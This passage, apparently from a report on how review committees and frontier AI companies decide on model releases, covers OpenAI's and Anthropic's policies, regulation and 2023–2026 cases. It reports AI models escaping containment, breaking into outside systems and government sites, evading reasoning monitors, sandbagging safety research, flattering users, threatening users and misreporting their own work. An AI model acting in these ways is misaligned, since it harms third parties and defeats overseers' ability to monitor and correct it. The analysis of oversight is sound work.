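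Harm in an approved study also doesn't prove that the board made a mistake. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. The lower level caused less eye disease, but more of the babies who received it died. The American Academy of Pediatrics then changed its guidelines to favour more oxygen. Judged by deaths alone, approving this trial would look like a failure, but without it doctors might have kept using the more dangerous level. The Office for Human Research Protections did find that the consent forms left out foreseeable risks.

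A board can also keep its harm rate low by approving only trivial studies, and the lost benefits would not appear in the figures.

A committee can affect outcomes before it sees a proposal by discouraging people from submitting one. When the University of California, San Francisco, set up a hospital assessment programme, requests for low-value technologies fell, apparently because many doctors thought the process wasn't worth the trouble. This may have saved a lot of money without any refusals, but the paperwork could also have put off doctors with good ideas. If a committee approves everything, it may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or its reputation may be keeping bad ones away.

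### Studies that could help

Researchers can avoid the problem of rare harms by testing whether committees notice mistakes. They could write invented proposals with serious flaws and randomly assign them to different methods of review, such as with and without an independent literature search. If one method caught 50 percent of the flaws and the other 70 percent, about 90 reviews with each method would usually be enough to show the difference. Including sound proposals would show how often each method leads to needless refusals. However, the test would cover only flaws its designers thought of, and members might read more carefully if they suspected a test.

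Old cases would make a more realistic test. In the Indian experiment on pay, loan officers judged real applications whose results the researchers already knew. A hospital committee could likewise judge ten-year-old files on devices that have since succeeded or failed, provided the members didn't recognise the devices. The test would still leave out devices that no hospital ever bought.

Neither test accounts for proposals that people never submit. To include their effect, a hospital group could introduce committees at its hospitals in random order, then compare spending and patients' results between hospitals that already have a committee and those still waiting for one. The comparison would cover every technology doctors used, whether or not it went through the committee, so it would include any deterrent effect. The study would need many hospitals and several years.

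A hospital that refuses a device can note which similar hospitals bought it and ask them for their results two years later. Those hospitals may have different patients or more experienced surgeons, so the comparison would be rough, but it would give the committee some evidence about whether it was right to refuse.

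## How frontier AI companies organise release decisions

AI companies designed their release committees without knowing which kinds of committee work, most of them since 2023. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first policy on dangerous models in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December. Both policies set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

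### Which OpenAI models need a review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the fullest public account of the company's release procedure. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It kept using the framework's thresholds in the meantime, and its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates a new model by them.

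At OpenAI, a deployment needs review if it could plausibly cross a threshold and no earlier report on safeguards covers the resulting risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. It also includes big changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, and small updates that turn out to make a model much more capable. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides.

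On paper, this trigger is better than those most banks and hospitals have. It compares a new version with the last report the committee accepted, so a series of small changes should not escape review. It also covers new uses of an old product, which a hospital's price limit does not.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks only three kinds of ability: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a danger without precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

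OpenAI tracks an ability in this way only if the company can measure it. Other worrying abilities, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests, go on a research list until the company understands them better. This is reasonable, since nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure, but it means the formal review is weakest for the least understood dangers.

The trigger also depends on OpenAI's own forecasts, because the company decides whether a model still in development is dangerous enough to review. In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release got out of its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review held shortly before release could not have prevented this. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what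 the model could do.

### The two reports

Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

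The tests have pass marks set in advance, but the Safety Advisory Group also uses its judgement. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an evaluation by outside experts.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. They then estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. If a model might help someone plan a cyberattack, for example, they might report how often it refuses to help, how often expert testers get round the refusals, and how quickly monitors catch the testers.

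The group then makes one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends deployment.
- It needs more evidence about how well the safeguards work.
- The safeguards are insufficient, and it recommends better ones or a more limited release.

This procedure requires the right information, including the claims on which safety depends and the evidence for each. But most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to. It must try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible for a routine update, but it could discourage members from asking for a long delay when they are worried.

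### Who decides at OpenAI

The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen, who makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Under the framework, the company's leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the full board can reverse the decision.

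OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release that the company's Safety Advisory Group has advised against, whereas university officials can't overrule an ethics board's refusal. In that respect, the group is more like a hospital's assessment committee.

In the earlier model, 4 percent of unsound proposals get through when two independent reviewers must both agree. If one reviewer can overrule the other's refusal, up to 20 percent get through. The board provides another check, but a reversal after launch may come too late, especially if the company has published the AI model's weights, the numbers that anyone can use to run a copy.

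Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI wants a mixture of experience and fresh views, but a member who hopes to stay has a reason not to annoy leadership. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a worried majority can't outvote a chair who isn't worried. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, which makes it harder to hide an overruled recommendation from them.

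Companies also need staff with time to write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Reviews before employees use a model

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to add reviews earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides that life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The table is based on a longer account in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

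| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's trained behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Anywhere that customers take it | The model's trained behaviour, filters and investigations of suspicious users |

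Before employees can use a model in their daily work, OpenAI tests whether it follows instructions and whether monitors would notice if it did not. One test replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release, the company reviews the alerts from internal use, runs further tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage.

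This is conditional approval, with the usual strengths and limits of a small trial. Suppose that employees give a model 100,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous. By the 3/*n* rule, it could still do something dangerous in up to 3 of every 100,000 tasks. If the public then gives it 10 million tasks a day, it could do something dangerous up to 300 times a day. OpenAI also learns little about misuse from the internal trial, because its employees are not trying to use the model to build weapons.

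The internal stage has its own risks because the model can now reach the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its other models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

OpenAI has also given the Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether to publish safety incidents, a decision that used to be less formal. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if people disagree, the group decides. The group therefore has more formal power over disclosing incidents than over releasing models.

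### Anthropic's Risk Reports and its trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Under version 2.2, from 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees hold no shares in the company.

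Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026, left release decisions with management but dropped the general promise to pause. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It could therefore continue developing a model it believed was very dangerous if its leaders thought another company was ahead. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though any company can do so.

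Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. Another reason is that thresholds had become hard to apply, which weakens a commitment to stop at them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

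Anthropic has replaced the old promise with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what the company is doing to prevent one, and must estimate the overall risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals.

Regular reports can cover risks that build up across several models, which a review of one release can miss. But they don't set a fixed point at which the company has to stop and decide. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told Time that danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. JPMorgan's traders also had regular reports, but the portfolio kept growing. Version 3.3 partly addresses the gap between reports by refining the rules for extra updates on individual models.

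Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the trust a bigger role. The company has to brief it regularly, and it can ask for an external review of a Risk Report. It must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, which reduces the problem seen in commercial ethics review, where the applicant picks the reviewer. These powers don't let the trust stop a release directly, but the directors it elects could tell management to stop one.

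Anthropic has also admitted to breaking its own rules. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The explanation is plausible, and few companies would have volunteered the information. But the same people broke the rule, judged how much the breach mattered and then relaxed the rule, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was sensible or just convenient for the company.

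### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spreads the work over several committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches an early warning level, staff draw up a response plan and send it to a corporate body for approval. This body may be the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Several councils give a plan more chances to be seriously challenged, but each council could also be less sure that the decision is its responsibility, as happened with the meetings at Karolinska.

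Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, has senior executives or their delegates make the final decision, based on a written assessment of the model's abilities and safeguards. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed OpenAI's most capable models. Microsoft's representatives had the advantage of not depending on OpenAI's chief executive for their jobs, but Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and planned to sell products based on the same models.

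### When a competitor is less careful

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without good ones. OpenAI may do so only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released such a model. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

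Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon from OpenAI's model, and its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so 10 succeed. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 90 percent. If the 990 people who failed all try the rival's model and 10 percent succeed, another 99 get help, for a total of 109.

If OpenAI lowered its standard to 91 percent, which is still stronger than the rival's, 90 people would succeed with OpenAI's model, and 91 of the remaining 910 would succeed with the rival's. The total would rise from 109 to 181, so OpenAI would break its condition on overall risk.

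But this assumes that a person's chance of getting past one company's safeguards is unrelated to their chance of getting past the other's. If 100 skilled people can defeat the rival's safeguards, and the only people who can defeat OpenAI's weakened ones are 90 of that same group, the total is 100 with or without OpenAI's change. The company would then be right that the change did no harm. To use the clause honestly, OpenAI would need evidence about who gets past each company's safeguards, as well as a comparison of the two success rates.

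OpenAI can also take rivals into account less formally. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. It does not have to announce that this affected its judgement. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower the standard for a release without OpenAI using the formal clause.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In version 3, Anthropic made the exception part of the policy's basic design by separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's condition is the vaguest. The company says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on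 whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

A company that never considered its rivals might lose customers to a more dangerous product without making anyone safer. But if every company promises only to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to announce a change is probably the most useful limit, because it lets outsiders dispute the facts. Universities, by contrast, are not allowed to drop the Common Rule's requirements for federally funded research just because a foreign laboratory has weaker ones.

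### The terms for outside assessors

Outside assessors could supply the independent evidence that these committees lack, but the companies set the terms on which assessors work. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

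The access was narrower than many researchers had expected, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

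OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the company says they have access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. But the rule that employees need the company's permission to speak to assessors is a serious weakness. At Johns Hopkins, board members' good questions about hexamethonium apparently never reached the investigator. An assessor would most want to meet an employee with a question like that, but that employee may be the least willing to ask for permission.

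Companies may also control what assessors publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that the company's legal and communications staff had to review and approve its report. Such a veto makes even favourable reports harder to trust, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a critical one. The 2026 programme has written rules on publication, waiting periods before disclosure, disputes and conflicts of interest.

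Redaction is a milder form of control. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence behind it. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers of a Risk Report a copy with few or no redactions, so someone outside the company can check whether the redacted passages matter.

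Payment is less of a problem in METR's evaluations than in commercial ethics review. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it does accept free use of their models. It still needs the companies' permission for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite it back. Fair terms would therefore include a fixed period of access that the company can't end early and a right to publish after removing only specific secrets.

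### What governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how internal governance ensures that these reviews happen. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It must also let employees report dangers anonymously, and it must share those reports with its directors every quarter.

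The act doesn't require a committee, an independent member or a veto, so a company could comply by disclosing that its chief executive decides everything. However, a company that breaks its own published framework can be penalised up to $1 million per violation. This makes the written procedure enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

OpenAI responded with a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's and in line with the California act. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which would give a later reviewer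 something definite to check. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, but the state will not decide which models they may release.

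The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in setting rules for how companies organise themselves internally. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define an acceptable level of risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if its risk is below that level. They must also make different people responsible for managing the risks, monitoring them, checking that the controls work, and overseeing the process at board level. Banks have long divided responsibility in a similar way, and the case of UBS shows that this can fail if everyone relies on the same figures.

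The code partly addresses that weakness by requiring independent outside evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. At OpenAI, the board of the company's Irish subsidiary exercises oversight under the code. Its directors have their own legal duties, but it is hard to imagine them overruling the chief executive in San Francisco on a major launch.

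The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check.

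## Release decisions on record, 2023 to 2026

A written procedure is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a launch date is close. Better evidence comes from decisions that companies have announced, reporters have uncovered or former employees have described. Few such decisions date from before 2026, and even the detailed accounts rarely name the person who decided.

### Bing's test in India

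In late 2022 Microsoft gave some users in India a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such uses first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared, it confirmed that the test had used an early GPT-4 without the board's review.

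The test produced a warning in November 2022, when a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot, called Sydney, was rude and unhelpful. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports of odd behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft, in a hurry to get ahead of Google, launched the new Bing in February 2023. Within days Sydney had produced messages threatening some users and urging a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions.

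A review beforehand might not have predicted any of this. But a board that had approved the test would probably have asked for its results before the worldwide launch.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, including some users' decisions to stop taking their medication. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

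*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of its decision to release a model update. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery, so the testers had no figure to support their unease. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

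The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. The training and the trial therefore had the same bias, much as UBS's risk controllers and traders relied on the same price history. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, would not have stopped the update either, because it does not track flattery as a danger. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the figures looked good.

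### A model that nobody could recall

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's own computers. That summer it also planned to publish a model with downloadable weights, which it could not recall after release. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

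Before publishing the model, OpenAI's researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this copy did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released the weights on 5 August. The approval depended mainly on the claim that nobody could make the model much more dangerous. OpenAI tested that claim directly, but it ran the test itself and relied on its own assumptions about what a hostile user would try.

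### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

Outsiders could check only part of the reason for the decision. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

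The restriction gave Project Glasswing's members a head start of only about two months, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. That lead is useful to a company that can repair its software in a week, but many organisations take far longer.

Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos on its managers' judgement, not because a threshold required it. Its Risk Report of August 2026 covers autonomous AI, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that the main dangers still did not include hacking. The managers deserve credit for their caution in April, but they could have decided the other way without breaking a rule.

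### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI has a threshold for hacking, and in August 2026 it had to apply the highest level, Critical, for the first time. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

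| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
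| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff reached the first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. The final rating used more evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

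This is strong evidence that the model was dangerous, since flaws that nobody had reported could not have been in its training data. The evidence for the safeguards is weaker. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and investigates suspicious accounts, so this figure is only a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

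OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The announcement did not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be about 3 percent, by the 3/*n* rule.

### What the 2025 policy called for

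Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI halted only part of its work on Astra. Training and tests that met the new controls continued while staff moved the rest to safer systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

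OpenAI could argue that the framework's published general text requires enough safeguards during development to reduce the risk, and does not demand a halt for its own sake. Continuing work in a properly isolated system may be no more dangerous than stopping. A weaker defence is that OpenAI did not rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and that the standards existed by then. That reading would let a company keep developing a dangerous model for as long as it left the rating unfinished.

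That defence depends on the isolation being good, and OpenAI was writing the isolation standard in the same weeks that it was deciding which work already met it. It was also both the applicant and the judge. The public release came 27 days after the first warning. A full halt of a few weeks would have been expensive, but it would have followed the plain meaning of a rule OpenAI had written when it was under less pressure.

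None of OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September names who made these decisions or mentions the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release the model. It regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and Astra was its best model for the purpose. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model with its strongest hacking abilities open at first only to a small group of testers.

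### What followed the Astra release

On the day of the launch, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

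OpenAI released Astra anyway because it seemed better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, a model that is good at evading monitors would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI had other evidence of good behaviour, such as the cheating test, and had seen Astra evade monitors mainly when asked to, but one of the safeguards had still become less reliable in the model that most needed them.

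Two months later, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without being told to, and did not admit it. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both findings, and the earlier one shows that the people who approved the release knew about this kind of risk.

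### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI had just reorganised its work on catastrophic risks when the Astra results arrived. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and had designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with one person responsible for biology and another for hacking, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

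"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, whose article for The Next Web had repeated the report without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and that all of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

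In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Outsiders can't tell from who reports to whom. The question matters for dangers that combine several abilities, such as a model using its hacking skill to interfere with its own training. Constantin thought that no single team now had a complete view of the dangers. Jain might have one, but she would then be overseeing the assessments as well as running the safeguards.

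### Two pauses in training

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI told the public about the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to fill a large gap in its monitoring. It had been monitoring its biggest training runs and its employees' use of new models, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it treats doubt as a reason to stop,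 whereas managers at JPMorgan responded to doubt about a limit by raising it.

The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used for the work being monitored, and OpenAI said the whole effort had caused great cost and delay. The monitoring also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, does not always accurately reflect what a model is doing.

Competition made the decision harder. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra may have been the first model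 whose development a leading AI company publicly slowed for that reason. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to arrange a joint pause with rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By then, employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely.

The new controls failed on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and the switch for stopping it did not work. OpenAI had restarted its large training run 23 days earlier, after deciding that its systems were secure enough. The escape may not have involved that run, but it suggests that the company had overestimated how well its systems were isolated.

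OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

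### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing refusals

During the second pause, OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). It was more persistent than earlier models in finishing its tasks, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and the other of whether it reported honestly what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It also tended not to check back for further directions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar’* (2026).

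OpenAI's 2026 decision is the clearest refusal on record. When the company updated GPT-4o in 2025, testers had doubts but no measurements, and it overruled them. In 2026 it had tests for the behaviour that worried people and compared the new version with one it had already approved, which made a bad result hard to dispute.

The refusal was also less of a sacrifice than most. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Customers therefore already had a very capable product. The news came out a day before the leaders of AI companies were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when a reputation for caution was useful. OpenAI might have found it harder to refuse a model that it needed to catch up with a rival. OpenAI released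 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Most refusals probably never become public, because a model that does badly in tests usually goes back for more training before anyone outside knows it exists. If outsiders can count 20 releases and one refusal, companies appear to refuse about 5 percent of their models. Four more unreported refusals would raise the actual rate to 20 percent without changing the public record.

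Outsiders also cannot tell whether the refusals were right, or whether committees had wanted to refuse some of the models that companies released. California's law requires companies to publish their procedures but not the advice behind each decision. Google DeepMind hardly appears among the best-documented cases, perhaps because it has had fewer problems or because it has said less about them.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

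The longest public argument over a threshold is about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy requires additional safeguards if its own models push its progress past a certain speed, or if the company expects them to. Because most of the evidence is inside the company, Anthropic has shown some of it to METR, a non-profit evaluator. For a 2025 review, it gave METR an unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic staff and the internal evidence behind an earlier threshold decision.

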